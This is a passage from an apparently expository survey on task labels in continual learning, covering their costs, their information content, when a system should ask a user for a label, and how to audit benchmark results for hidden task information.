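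*SPIRE* (Jia, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that identifies its task by running small experiments. It learned three kinds of simulated control: moving a point to a target, posing a three-jointed arm, and holding still against an unseen force. For each kind, the tasks came in the order A, B, X, C and then A again. The first observation was the same in every task, so it could not show which task was current. From this starting state, the controller can push in each direction in turn for up to 24 steps and record whether the outcome improves. In the point-moving version, the target is to the right in task A and to the left in task X, so the same pushes give opposite results. The controller compares the pattern of results with those it has stored, then reloads an old policy or starts a new one.

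When task A returned, SPIRE used its original policy for 98.3% of the steps. But with two directions of movement, probing needs at least 8 steps, so it can take up between 6% and 19% of a 128-step trial. The body also returned to its resting state between trials, and tasks changed only at those points, so the controller had a hint about when to check.

Jia and colleagues also measured the effect of a boundary signal by running EWC and SI with and without notice of when each task began. The table shows how much of their original score on task A the controllers had lost when A came back, averaged over eight runs. Negative numbers are improvements.

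| Method | Notified of task starts | Point | Arm | Unseen force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Yes | 13.1% | 10.4% | 2.4% |
| EWC | No | 9.2% | 14.0% | 3.1% |
| SI | Yes | 9.3% | 12.7% | 3.8% |
| SI | No | 5.7% | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| Recurrent network, no protection | No | 8.5% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| SPIRE | No | −1.8% | −3.4% | 3.5% |

The signal gave no consistent benefit. But the unprotected network also lost less than 10%, so a well-timed penalty had little forgetting to prevent. We can't tell from these tasks how much the signal would help on harder ones.

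In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) want label-free training to be the standard for continual agents. They propose ten properties for such an agent, and the first sets the conditions under which evidence for the others should count. The whole learning system should receive no task identities or boundary signals, run continuously without resets, and keep learning throughout. They call the ten properties desirable, not necessary, so an agent that uses labels could still be a continual learner by their account.

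None of the agents above meets all three conditions. Meinert and colleagues judge that 3RL acts without labels but trains with knowledge of the task, because of its two replay stores, and that it still relies on resets. OWL uses known task boundaries to add heads and empty its replay store, and it grows with every task. SPIRE's trials also include resets. One experiment that meets all three conditions, by Anand and Precup, takes place in Jelly Bean World, a simulated world that never restarts, where the rewards change on a schedule the agent doesn't know. The agent adds two value estimates, one that changes slowly and retains what holds in general, and one that adapts quickly to current conditions and fades. It needs no task label because it never divides its experience into tasks.

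The rule allows instructions that tell the agent what outcome a person wants, as long as they don't reveal a task identity defined by the experimenter. As Meinert and colleagues write, "task-free does not mean objective-free". An instruction whose wording stays the same throughout a task would break the rule, because it works as a task label.

### The case for keeping labels

An agent without task labels must infer the task from other evidence, often the reward. In a simulator, a program that knows the goal can compute the reward at every step, but when a robot is working in a building, there may be nobody to compute it. OWL's bandit would then have nothing to check its predictions against, and 3RL would lose one of its inputs. Having a user name the task may require far less supervision than providing a reward at every step.

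An agent may also need to know the task before it has enough evidence to infer it. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the value an agent loses by inferring the task instead of being told it. The bound assumes that the inferred context predicts the next states and rewards nearly as well as the task's true identity would. This assumption is least plausible in the first steps of an episode, when the agent has hardly any history. Those steps may matter most, as when a robot learns how fragile a cup is by squeezing it and may break it.

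An agent can also use a label without trusting it completely. In the lever example, a label for mode 1 that is right 95% of the time would raise the starting probability of that mode from 50% to 95%. If the mode doesn't switch, one press without a payoff lowers that probability to 83%, a second to 54% and a third to 23%. The agent acts on the label from the first step and abandons it after three presses in a row without a payoff.

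## Spending a limited budget of task labels

A router that guesses the task from an image, or an agent that guesses it from rewards, would often do better with an occasional true label. Whether labels are worth buying depends on their cost, which researchers disagree about. Douillard and Lesort call task labels costly, like any other supervision, and say they may be unavailable or may mark only a few of the changes in a stream. Lesort writes in the thesis that task labelling "is cheap and may significantly help", at least during training, and that a learner without it is more likely to diverge. Yet *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019), which Lesort co-wrote, counts task identifiers among the annotations that are expensive and slow to produce.

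Most of this disagreement disappears once we count how many labels a system needs and ask who has to supply them.

### Who pays, and how often

During training, the developer supplies the task labels, usually once per task change. In the case of the photo program that learns cats and dogs one month and cows and horses the next, the developers only have to note the date of the switch, which their folder names probably record already. If the tasks have different classes, the class labels reveal the task, as in the labels trick from Zeno and colleagues, so the developer doesn't have to add task labels.

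Task labels take more work to obtain when nobody chose to change the task. If a robot's floor becomes slippery without anyone noticing, someone has to search the recordings to find when it happened. Harrison, Sharma and colleagues (2019) warn in *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* that finding the switches in an existing data stream can be difficult or expensive.

Users of a system that needs task labels at test time must provide one with every query. If the system answers a million queries and naming the task takes two seconds, its users spend about 556 hours on labels. Marking 19 changes in a training stream takes about three hours, even at ten minutes per change. So Lesort can say that training labels take little effort and still object to needing labels at test time.

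The kind of label also matters. Meinert and colleagues point out that a task identity can guide the choice of behaviour, while a boundary signal can mark when the learner should consolidate what it knows. EWC needs only the time of each task change, so paying someone to name the tasks as well would waste money.

### How much information the labels carry

Suppose a stream has $T$ steps and $k$ changes among $m$ tasks. A change can fall in any of the $T-1$ gaps between steps, so the changes can be placed in $\binom{T-1}{k}$ ways. The first stretch can belong to any of the $m$ tasks, and each later stretch to any task except the one before it, which gives $m(m-1)^k$ ways to name them. The number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick out one possibility is the base-2 logarithm of the count:

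$$\underbrace{\log_2 \binom{T-1}{k}}_{\text{when}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log_2 m + k \log_2 (m-1)}_{\text{which}}$$

With 10,000 steps, 19 changes and 5 tasks, this comes to the following.

| What the labels specify | Bits |
|---|---|
| When the 19 changes happen | 196 |
| Which task each of the 20 stretches belongs to | 40 |
| A separate label for every example, ignoring the order | 23,219 |

Labelling every example separately takes almost a hundred times as many bits as recording only the points where the task changes and the task names, because neighbouring examples nearly always share a task. The change points carry about five times as much information as the names. These figures assume that every arrangement is equally likely. If the task changes every Monday, a calendar gives the change points without any labels.

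An annotator can exploit this structure without having watched the stream. Suppose that no task in the example lasts fewer than 100 steps. The annotator labels every hundredth example, which takes 100 labels. If two neighbouring labels agree, the task did not change between them, because any other task that fit in the gap would have lasted fewer than 100 steps. If they differ, exactly one change lies between them, and the annotator finds it by repeatedly labelling the middle example of the remaining gap, which takes at most 7 more labels. This recovers the task of every example with at most 100 + 19 × 7 = 233 labels, about 2% of the examples.

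Rounding the times saves more bits. Locating the changes only to within blocks of 100 steps takes 67 bits instead of 196. For a method such as EWC, rounding to the start of the block is safer, because a slightly early signal does less harm than a late one.

If no task ever returns, task names add no information for a learner that is told when the task changes, because it can number the tasks itself with a counter. Even in the example with five tasks, about 7 of the 40 bits only record each task's number. The other 33 record which stretches belong to the same task, which a counter can't recover. This applies only to bare numbers, since a name such as "French invoices" may tell a learner something about a task it has never seen.

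### What missing labels cost an online learner

The same count appears in the theory of online prediction, where a learner makes a prediction at each step and then sees the right answer. The learner combines the predictions of $n$ experts, which are fixed prediction rules, by weight. Its regret is its loss minus the loss of the best sequence of experts chosen in hindsight. If that sequence keeps returning to a few experts, each of them corresponds to a task.

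Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, took up a problem posed by Yoav Freund, who had suggested that regret should be proportional to the number of bits needed to describe the best sequence of experts. Besides the bits for when the best expert changes and which expert takes over, this includes $\log_2 \binom{n}{m}$ bits for choosing the $m$ useful experts out of $n$. A learner can achieve this regret by running a separate copy of a simpler algorithm for every possible set of $m$ experts, but with 20,000 experts and sets of three, that means 1.3 trillion copies.

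Their own algorithm keeps one weight per expert. After each step it multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks as the expert's loss grows, then mixes in a little of the weights from earlier steps. An expert that once did well therefore keeps a higher weight than one that never did, and its weight can recover quickly when it starts doing well again. The algorithm's regret bound is at most about twice Freund's figure, apart from a small term, because it counts the term for the times of the changes twice.

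They tested it on seven stretches of 200 steps with 20,000 experts, three of them useful. In each stretch, the good expert had an expected squared loss of 0.0075 per step, and the others had 0.083. An algorithm without memory recovered equally slowly after every change, while theirs recovered faster whenever an old expert returned. In a longer test with ten useful experts in rotation, theirs did slightly worse than the algorithm without memory on the first round, when every expert was new, and better on later rounds.

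We can use Freund's count to estimate how much labels would help in the shorter test. With the prediction rule that Bousquet and Warmuth used for squared loss, the regret bound is half the natural logarithm of the number of possibilities, or 35 units of loss. About 18 of these are for the times, 3 for the names and 14 for finding the three good experts. Labels would remove at most the first two parts, or 21 units. The best sequence of experts itself loses about 10.5 over the whole run.

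Herbster, Pasteris and Tse (2020), in *Online Multitask Learning with Long-Term Memory*, extend this to several streams at once, such as the sensor readings of several drones. They use the word "task" for a stream, which the learner always knows, and "mode" for what this article calls a task, which it doesn't. With one stream, the bound on extra mistakes is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\left(m \log \tfrac{n}{m} + \log m + k \log \tfrac{T-1}{k}\right) T}$$

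Because of the square root, halving the information the learner lacks lowers this bound by about 30%, not by half.

The lack of long-term memory has been compared to catastrophic forgetting, since an algorithm without it has to find the right expert again at every switch. In the stream with 20 stretches and five tasks, and with 20,000 experts to choose from, identifying an expert from the full set for each stretch takes 286 bits. Choosing five experts once and then naming one of them for each stretch takes 105 bits. Specifying the switch times takes another 196 bits in either case.

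These bounds assume that the learner is told the right answer after every prediction and that the experts never change. But a neural network has to train its own experts and can damage them, and a deployed classifier usually isn't told the right answers. In these systems, a missing task label can hurt performance far more than the bounds imply.

### Experiments with only some of the labels

Harrison and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that vary the share of task information a learner receives. Their method, MOCA, predicts the next value in a stream while estimating how many steps ago the task last changed. For each possible number of steps, it keeps a version of its predictor adapted to exactly that many recent examples, and it weights the versions by how well they predicted the latest example.

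Suppose the task changes with a probability of 0.2 at each step, and that the old task's predictor gives the latest value a probability density of 0.01 while a fresh predictor gives it 0.1. The probability that the task has just changed rises from 0.2 to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.01} = 0.71$$

With a boundary signal, the user can set this probability to 1 before the learner makes its prediction.

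In the experiment, each task was a wave with its own height and starting point, and the learner had to predict the wave's value at a given position. The task changed with a probability of 0.2 per step, so a test run of 400 steps had about 80 changes. Harrison and colleagues marked each change with a fixed probability, which they varied separately for training and testing. A test rate of 0.5 would mark about 40 changes per run. They marked only changes, so even at a rate of 1 the learner could wrongly infer a change where there was none.

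Marking more changes at test time improved the predictions, but marking changes during training made almost no difference. This is a counterexample to a simple reading of Wortsman and colleagues, who hold that a task identity at test time doesn't help a model that never had one in training. A boundary signal has no numbering for the model to learn, so it can help even if the model never had one in training.

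The signals helped because the position alone doesn't identify the current wave, so the learner makes at least one badly informed prediction after an unmarked change. The signals should matter less when the input identifies the task, and Harrison and colleagues found this on Rainbow MNIST, which shows digits in different colours, sizes and rotations. Complete information about the changes at test time had a minimal effect, because MOCA could detect a task change from the image before it had to classify the digit. The same information did help during training, mostly when changes were frequent.

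Training labels are still useful in continual learning. EWC and the copying methods need the task boundary to protect old tasks from new ones. MOCA doesn't need this protection because it learns from a whole recorded stream, which it can revisit. It also receives the true answer after every prediction, so it detects many unmarked changes.

How useful a signal is depends on how long the learner would take to notice the task change without it. If the learner would make two mistakes before noticing, each signal prevents up to two mistakes, however often the task changes. Signaling half of the changes would therefore prevent mistakes on up to 20% of steps if the task changes every five steps, but on only up to 0.2% if it changes every 500.

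Some robot training data has very few task labels. *Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning with Base Skill Priors under Unstructured Data* (2023) describes datasets in which people operate a simulated robot out of curiosity, with no assigned task. A written instruction describes what the robot is doing in 1% of the data. The robot can still learn how to move from the other 99%, and it learns to connect movements to words from the labelled part. The robot doesn't learn its tasks in stages, so these datasets don't show how sparse labels affect forgetting.

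### What partial labels do on static data

The closest measurements of partial labelling come from research on group robustness, which aims to make a classifier work well for every group in its data, including rare ones. A group label identifies an example's group, much as a task label identifies its task. All the groups are available throughout training, so the classifier doesn't forget any of them.

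*BARACK* (2022) presents a method that trains a model on the few examples with group labels, uses it to guess the missing labels, and then trains the classifier to do well on every group. With 1% to 33% of the examples labelled, depending on the dataset, it was more accurate on the worst group than methods that used no group information. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 16 labelled examples per group were enough for this improvement, although the smallest group had 1,387 training examples. With more labels, results came closer to those of full labelling. Training only on the labelled examples did much worse, so the labels helped mainly by making it possible to guess the groups of the other examples.

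Extra labels can also stop helping. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), accuracy on the minority group rose with the share of labelled examples and then levelled off, at a point that differed between datasets. The method uses the labels partly to estimate how common each group is, and the error of that estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. For a group that makes up 10% of the data, 100 labels give a standard error of 3 percentage points, and 400 labels give 1.5.

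A developer with a continual stream could copy the two-step approach by collecting a few task labels, training a task predictor on them, and using it to fill in the rest. The curve may not look similar, because a wrong task prediction can lead the system to overwrite something it can't relearn.

### Scarce class labels are a different problem

Many papers on continual learning with few labels are about class labels rather than task labels. In *Continual Learning on a Diet* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024), the learner gets a stream of images of which only a small part, for example 1%, have class labels. The paper's method, DietCL, learns from the labelled and unlabelled images together within a fixed limit on computing, and it beat earlier methods by 2% to 4% on three large datasets. But DietCL has all the task information it needs, and uses it to keep a store of old examples balanced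 by task and to compare only the current step's classes on new examples.

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples a person should label. *Active Learning for Continual Learning* (2025) gives the learner a labeling budget for each task, which it uses to get class names rather than task labels. The learner already knows which task it is in. There seem to be no published experiments in which a learner chooses when to request a task label.

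In class-incremental learning, a class label also provides the task label. With 100 classes split equally into ten tasks, the class label carries 6.6 bits, of which 3.3 identify the task. In domain-incremental learning, the class label carries no information about the task.

### When to ask the user

A system that infers the task can ask the user when it is unsure. Let $p$ be the probability that the inferred task is right, $a$ the accuracy with the right task, $b$ the accuracy with a wrong one, and $c$ the price of a question, measured in correct answers. If a wrong answer costs the user five dollars and a question fifty cents' worth of time, $c$ is 0.10. Without asking, the expected accuracy is $pa + (1-p)b$, and with asking it is $a$, minus the price. Asking pays when

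$$(1-p)(a-b) > c$$

which means when the chance of a wrong task, times the accuracy lost by it, exceeds the price. With $a = 0.95$, $b = 0$ and $c = 0.10$, the system should ask when $1-p$ is above 0.105, so when its confidence is below about 0.89.

Suppose a system has a confidence of 0.98 on half of its inputs and 0.70 on the other half. If it never asks for the task label, it gets 79.8% right. If it always asks, it gets 95% right, but subtracting 10 points for the questions leaves 85%. If it asks only about the uncertain half, it gets about 94% right, or 89% after subtracting 5 points.

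The threshold depends heavily on $b$. If a wrong task still gives the right answer 70% of the time, as can happen when tasks share their classes, the system should ask only when its confidence is below 0.60. In some systems, asking is almost never worthwhile. On 20 tasks, the true task label raised the accuracy of the adapter from Fu and colleagues by only 1.65 percentage points, so asking about every image is worthwhile only if the penalty for each question is less than 0.0165 correct answers. The router was wrong about half the time, so even asking only about its mistakes would gain only about 0.03 correct answers per question.

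Looking at the confidence alone can also waste questions. A system may be unsure of the task and still be sure of the answer. In the earlier example of a dog photographed in summer or winter, "dog" is the likeliest answer in either season, so learning the season changes nothing. The exact value of a label for input $x$ is

$$V(x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, \max_j P(j \mid x, k) \;-\; \max_j \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, P(j \mid x, k)$$

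where $k$ runs over the tasks and $j$ over the possible answers. The first part is the expected accuracy if the system learns the task before answering, and the second is the accuracy of its best answer now. For the dog, both are equal and $V$ is zero. For a picture that contains two digits, when either could be the one to name, $V$ is one half. The system should ask when $V(x)$ exceeds $c$.

One answer can cover several inputs. If the user will send ten pages from the same document and the system couldn't identify the task from them, asking at the start is worth ten times as much as asking about a single page, and the threshold in the main example rises from 0.89 to about 0.99. If the system would identify the task by itself after three pages, asking is worth only about three times as much.

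Sometimes the system can ask only a fixed number of questions. It should then save them for the inputs with the highest $V$, but it has to decide about each input before it sees the later ones. Two methods for class labels deal with the same problem. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) lets a system request one class label on each of a fixed fraction of test batches, and paces the requests over the stream. *TAPS* (2025) decides about each input as it arrives, using a threshold that it adjusts along the way. With a fixed threshold, a system that has 500 questions for 10,000 inputs could use them all on a hard task at the start, before the other tasks arrive.

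### When the confidence is wrong

The rule works only if the confidence is calibrated, so that a reported 0.90 is right about 90% of the time. Networks are often overconfident on inputs from other tasks, as SupSup was on photographs. If a router reports 0.95 for a group of inputs but is right on only 70% of them, the system won't ask for labels. It then loses 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 correct answers per input to avoid a penalty of 0.10 for asking. Underconfidence does less harm here. If a router reports 0.80 but is right 97% of the time, the system asks and takes the 0.10 penalty to gain about 0.03.

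To check the calibration, a developer has to use some of the task labels to measure the router's accuracy within groups of inputs that have similar reported confidence. With 50 labels in a group whose true accuracy is 90%, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to detect a router that reports 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time, but not to distinguish 89% accuracy from 92%, so the threshold will be approximate.

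Because the system only asks for a task label when its confidence is low, the answers can't reveal its errors on inputs where it reports 0.99. The simplest remedy is to also ask about a small random sample of the confident inputs, perhaps one in fifty. If each question counts as a loss of 0.10 correct answers, this sampling loses 0.002 correct answers per confident input. It should continue while the system is in use, since each new task can introduce new routing errors.

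## Checking and reporting which labels a result depended on

A score such as "84% on CIFAR-100 after 20 tasks" could come from a system that got the task label with every test image, only during training, or never. The same network can score sixty points higher under one of these conditions than under another. To judge such a result, readers need to know what task information the system had, and some of this is often only in the code, not the paper.

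### Codes for the label conditions

Wortsman and colleagues use a short code to describe experiments. The first letter is G if the learner is given the task identity during training and N if it isn't, and the second letter does the same for test time. A third letter is s if the tasks share one set of answers and u if each task has its own.

Three letters allow eight codes, but Wortsman and colleagues use only four: GG, GNs, GNu and NNs. They merge GGs and GGu into GG because a learner that knows the task can add it to a shared label. For example, if it knows that a picture uses scrambling pattern 3 and recognises a 7, it can also answer "pattern 3, digit 7". They drop NGs and NGu because they see no use for task labels at test time when there were none in training, although MOCA did gain from boundary signals given only at test time. They drop NNu because new class names reveal a new task,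 which makes the experiment GNu.

That last argument depends on no class appearing in more than one task. In blurry streams some classes do, so NNu is a real condition there, and an auditor should keep the code.

| Code | Usual name | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| GG | Task-incremental | BatchE; HAT with the task known; EWC with a head per task |
| GNs | Domain-incremental | EWC and SI on Permuted MNIST, naming only the digit |
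| GNu | Class-incremental | iCaRL; EWC with one head for all classes; SupSup when it searches for the mask |
| NNs | None | BGD on Permuted MNIST; SupSup when it opens its own masks |
| NNu | None | The energy-based model on gradual Split MNIST |

EWC appears three times because each code describes an experiment rather than a method. One plain sentence in a paper is often enough to assign the code. For example, *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) explains that task identifiers serve only to divide the output layer for the training loss, and that the layer acts as one classifier over all classes at test time, so its class-incremental results are GNu.

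In these codes, G can stand for either a task identity or a boundary signal, and N at test time covers both single images and groups of images from one task. A paper's stated aims also don't reliably show which labels its experiments used. *A continual learning survey* (2019) lists needing neither task boundaries nor test-time labels among the properties of an ideal method, but its own experiments are task-incremental and supply both.

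### Task information that nobody announced

A system can receive task information in ways that the paper's summary doesn't mention. Each of these ways has a typical sign in the paper or code, and a control run can show how much the result depends on it.

| Source of information | Sign | Control run |
|---|---|---|
| A step that runs at each boundary | A line that runs "after each task", or a learning rate that restarts with every task | Run the step on a schedule that doesn't line up with the tasks, or blend each task into the next |
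| A replay store balanced by task | A fixed quota of examples per task | Fill the store by reservoir sampling |
| Class names that give the task away | A loss over only the classes in the batch, or output units that open for new names | Mix in some images of other tasks' classes, or give every task the same answers |
| A number of tasks fixed in advance | The total number of tasks in a formula, or masks and heads allocated beforehand | Halve and double the number of tasks without changing the settings |
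| Test batches from a single task | A test script that loads one task at a time | Shuffle all the test images together and classify them one by one |
| Scaling computed for each task | A mean or maximum taken from each task's data | Fix one scaling before training starts |

A system didn't depend on label information if its score doesn't fall in a control run that removes that information. If the score does fall, the original result may still be valid, but only for users who can supply the same information.

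Information about task boundaries can be hard to spot. When Wortsman and colleagues ran SupSup without task labels, each scrambling pattern lasted 1,000 batches, and SupSup decided whether to start a new mask every 100 batches. If the count starts with the first batch, every change of task coincides with a decision, and no old mask ever trains on a new pattern. With 1,050 batches per pattern, half of the changes would fall between decisions, and the old mask would train on the wrong data for 50 batches. SupSup was also limited to 2,500 masks, the same as the number of patterns, so the limit included information about the number of tasks.

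The control for replay stores matters most when tasks share classes or differ in size. If every task has ten classes of its own and every class has the same number of images, a quota per task and a quota per class produce the same store.

A single system can combine several of these sources. Rajasegaran, Khan and colleagues (2020) call their method, *iTAML*, task-agnostic because it predicts the task at test time. It makes this prediction from a group of images that all come from the same task. For each image it records the highest score among each task's classes, then averages these scores over the group and picks the task with the highest average. It then adjusts the network with one training step on stored images from that task. The groups contained 20 images for CIFAR-100, 50 for a 100-class part of ImageNet and 100 for all of ImageNet. The paper discloses all this and shows that larger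 groups make task prediction more accurate.

iTAML also uses the number of tasks. After each round of training, the weights move a fraction $\eta = e^{-\beta t / T}$ of the way towards the average of the versions adapted to each task, where $t$ is the current task, $T$ is the total number of tasks and $\beta$ is 1. With ten tasks, the fraction falls from 0.90 at the first task to 0.37 at the last. If a developer planned for ten tasks and twenty arrived, it would fall to 0.14, and the network would learn the last tasks much more slowly.

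On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, iTAML scored 77.79% with groups of 20 images, against the 33.5% that Kim, Xiao and colleagues measured on single images. The two set-ups may have differed in other ways, so grouping may not account for the whole gap. Kim, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning Based on OOD Detection and Task Masking*, object that test samples usually come one by one. Their system, CLOM, classifies single images, and its accuracy over six experiments averaged 87.6% with the task label and 67.9% without it. Researchers can measure both accuracies for any class-incremental system with one extra test run that restricts its answers to the right task's classes.

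Testing a trained model directly for knowledge of the task may seem simpler than a control run. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which studies the classification of radar signals, tries this with the score

$$\tilde{\pi}_i = \frac{M_{ii} - c_i}{1 - c_i}$$

Here $M_{ii}$ is the share of predictions for task $i$'s inputs that fall among task $i$'s classes, and $c_i$ is the largest share of predictions for any other task's inputs that fall among those same classes. If 70% of a task's own predictions fall in its classes and the highest share for any other task is 40%, the score is 0.5. Chance gives 0 and perfect identification gives 1. The average score was 0.37 for joint training and 0.22 for a replay method. The scores closely followed the difficulty of the tasks, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.88, and the paper concludes that it would be a mistake to read them as leakage,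 meaning that the models had picked up task identity from training.

### How the division into tasks shapes the score

A result also depends on where the experimenter drew the task boundaries, even if the learner never saw them. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that forgetting can't be computed without boundaries, because it compares accuracy on a task right after the learner trains on it to accuracy on the same task later.

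Suppose a network trains on four equal stretches of data, A to D, with no boundary signal, and reaches these accuracies (invented for the example).

| Accuracy on | After A | After B | After C | After D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| B | – | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| C | – | – | 100% | 80% |
| D | – | – | – | 100% |

The final average accuracy is 70%. If each stretch counts as a task, accuracy on A, B and C drops by 60, 40 and 20 points, so average forgetting is 40 points. If A and B form one task and C and D another, accuracy on the first task falls from 75% to 50%, so forgetting is 25 points. The network, its training and its final accuracy are the same in both cases. An auditor can compare final accuracies here, but needs to know how the stretches were grouped into tasks to interpret a forgetting score.

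When the learner uses the task boundaries, final accuracy changes too. Korte and colleagues consider replay the strongest case, because how the data is divided into tasks can determine which old data the learner sees.

They also tested a small network with no protection against forgetting. This student network learned to imitate a teacher network whose weights moved gradually along a fixed path. They divided 10,000 training examples equally among 5, 10 or 50 tasks along the path. With more tasks, the student better remembered the parts of the path that resembled the final task and forgot more of the dissimilar parts. Reversing the order of the tasks reversed the pattern, and shuffling them removed any link between a task's place on the path and how well the student remembered it. However, the teacher stayed fixed within each task, so the student was trained on 5 versions of the teacher with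 5 tasks and 50 versions with 50 tasks. Changing the number of tasks therefore changed the training data as well as the task boundaries.

In class-incremental learning, the number of classes per task can change which method looks best. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) collects CIFAR-100 scores for methods that see each image once and store 1,000 images, and compares them with the scores of its own baseline, RanDumb, which stores no images. RanDumb passes the pixels through a fixed random function, keeps a running average for each class, and picks the class with the nearest average after correcting for how the features vary.

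| Method | 10 tasks of 10 classes | 50 tasks of 2 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 15.7% | 8.3% |
| DER++ | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| GDumb | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| RanDumb | 28.6% | 28.6% |

DER++ beats GDumb in the first column but scores about half as high as GDumb in the second. GDumb trains only on its class-balanced store and RanDumb only updates averages, so neither depends on how the stream is divided. Baselines like these help an auditor, because if a method's lead over them disappears when the stream is divided differently, the lead came from the original division.

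Prabhu and colleagues also tested methods that train prompts for a pre-trained transformer. The first task had two classes and every later task had one. Accuracy collapsed for most of the prompt methods, while a simple classifier on the transformer's frozen features reached between 60% and 97% of joint training's accuracy on seven datasets. They suggest that a prompt trained to separate 20 or 50 classes produces features that also help with later classes, while a prompt trained on one or two learns little. They kept each method's original settings, so better tuning might recover some of the lost accuracy. Even so, a score from tasks of 20 classes is poor evidence of how well a method will work in a product that adds one class at a time.

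The length of the sequence has a similar effect. When Farquhar and Gal tested Split MNIST with a single head, two tasks were too few to distinguish a method that stored 40 images per task from one that replayed generated images. The difference became clear only with more tasks.

Real streams often have no natural tasks, so someone has to choose where to cut them. Filat, Hussain and colleagues (*Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, 2026) cut 40 weeks of internet traffic from a Czech provider into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gave about 31, 9 and 6 tasks. A transformer forecast the average connection duration for 100 addresses ten minutes ahead. The stream, model and training budget were the same for all three splits. Forgetting here is the rise in error on an old task above its earlier minimum, so a negative number is an improvement.

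| Method | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | Forgetting, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 5.71 |
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | 2.15 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.27 |
| Learning without forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | −0.54 |

EWC has the highest error with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. At 44 days, its lead over Learning without Forgetting is tiny and could be noise, but its lead over replay is 13%. Someone who saw only the 9-day results would conclude that plain training causes little forgetting and needs no protection against it.

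The errors in different columns aren't strictly comparable, because Filat and colleagues divided the target by the largest value in each task's training data, so the unit of error depends on how the data are divided into tasks. The scaling also acts as a hidden task label, since converting a forecast to seconds requires knowing which task's maximum to multiply by.

They also propose a check that requires no training. It measures how much the data differ between neighbouring tasks and between distant ones, then moves every boundary at random by up to a day and measures again. The average change was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks, so the shortest tasks were the most sensitive to boundary placement. But the 44-day division, the most stable by this check, also gave the highest errors. The check can identify a fragile division, but it can't determine which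 task length to use. It is safest to repeat the experiment with several lengths.

### An audit of one result

In an invented example, a paper reports that a "task-free" method scores 84% on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, against 70% for the best earlier method. The "task-free" method starts from a pre-trained transformer and trains an adapter and an output layer for each task. At test time, it uses the adapter whose prediction has the lowest entropy.

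The auditor starts with the scenario code. Each task has its own five classes, so the class names identify the task during training, but at test time the system must choose among all 100 classes. The correct code is therefore GNu, not NN. The training script allocates 20 adapters in advance, starts using a new one at every task boundary, and stores 100 images per task. The test script loads one task at a time and chooses one adapter for each batch of 64 images.

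The auditor then removes this information one piece at a time, leaving earlier pieces out in later runs because the effects can interact. Each score is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of about one point.

| Run | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As published | 84% |
| Test images shuffled and classified one at a time | 72% |
| Also: a jump in the loss opens adapters, not the boundary | 66% |
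| Also: reservoir sampling fills the store | 66% |
| Also: room for 40 adapters | 65% |

Grouping the test images added 12 points, and the boundary signal added 6. The quota per task made no difference, as expected when all classes are equally common, and the limit on adapters made no clear difference.

All comparisons use the same transformer. Plain sequential training scores 31%, a nearest-average classifier on frozen features 70%, and joint training 91%. With the true task label, the method scores 95% and a separate small network per task scores 96%. The method therefore retains each task well but loses 23 points by choosing the wrong adapter. When the task is known, it has no advantage over separate networks.

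Finally, the auditor changes how the classes are divided into tasks, while still classifying single images and supplying task boundaries in training. The method scores 77% with 10 tasks of ten classes, 72% with 20 tasks of five, and 58% with 50 tasks of two. The frozen baseline stays at 70%. With one class per task, the method scores 1%. Each output layer then has a single unit, whose probability is always 1, so every adapter has an entropy of zero and the system can only guess.

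Farquhar and Gal ask researchers to meet the conditions of a realistic test or state clearly which ones they did not meet. A sound report of this result would state the following:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Label conditions | GNu; class names identify the task in training |
| Boundary signal | Yes, it opens an adapter for each task |
| Test inputs | Single images, with all tasks mixed |
| Number of tasks | Fixed at 20 before training |
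| Stored data | 2,000 images, 100 per task |
| Division | Five classes per task, assigned at random in each of five runs |
| Accuracy | 72% without the task label, 95% with it |
| Accuracy without boundary signals | 65%, with a reservoir store and room for 40 adapters |
| Baselines without the label | Plain training 31%, frozen features 70%, joint training 91% |
| Baseline with the label | Separate networks 96% |
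| Other divisions | 77% with 10 tasks, 58% with 50, 1% with 100; frozen features 70% throughout |

The division of classes into tasks needs its own line because the benchmark's name doesn't determine it. Korte and colleagues note that researchers run Split CIFAR-100 with 2 to 50 classes per task, and often assign the classes at random for every run. The paper's main claim would then be that the method scores 72% on single images when given the task boundaries in training, two points above a frozen network that needs no task information.
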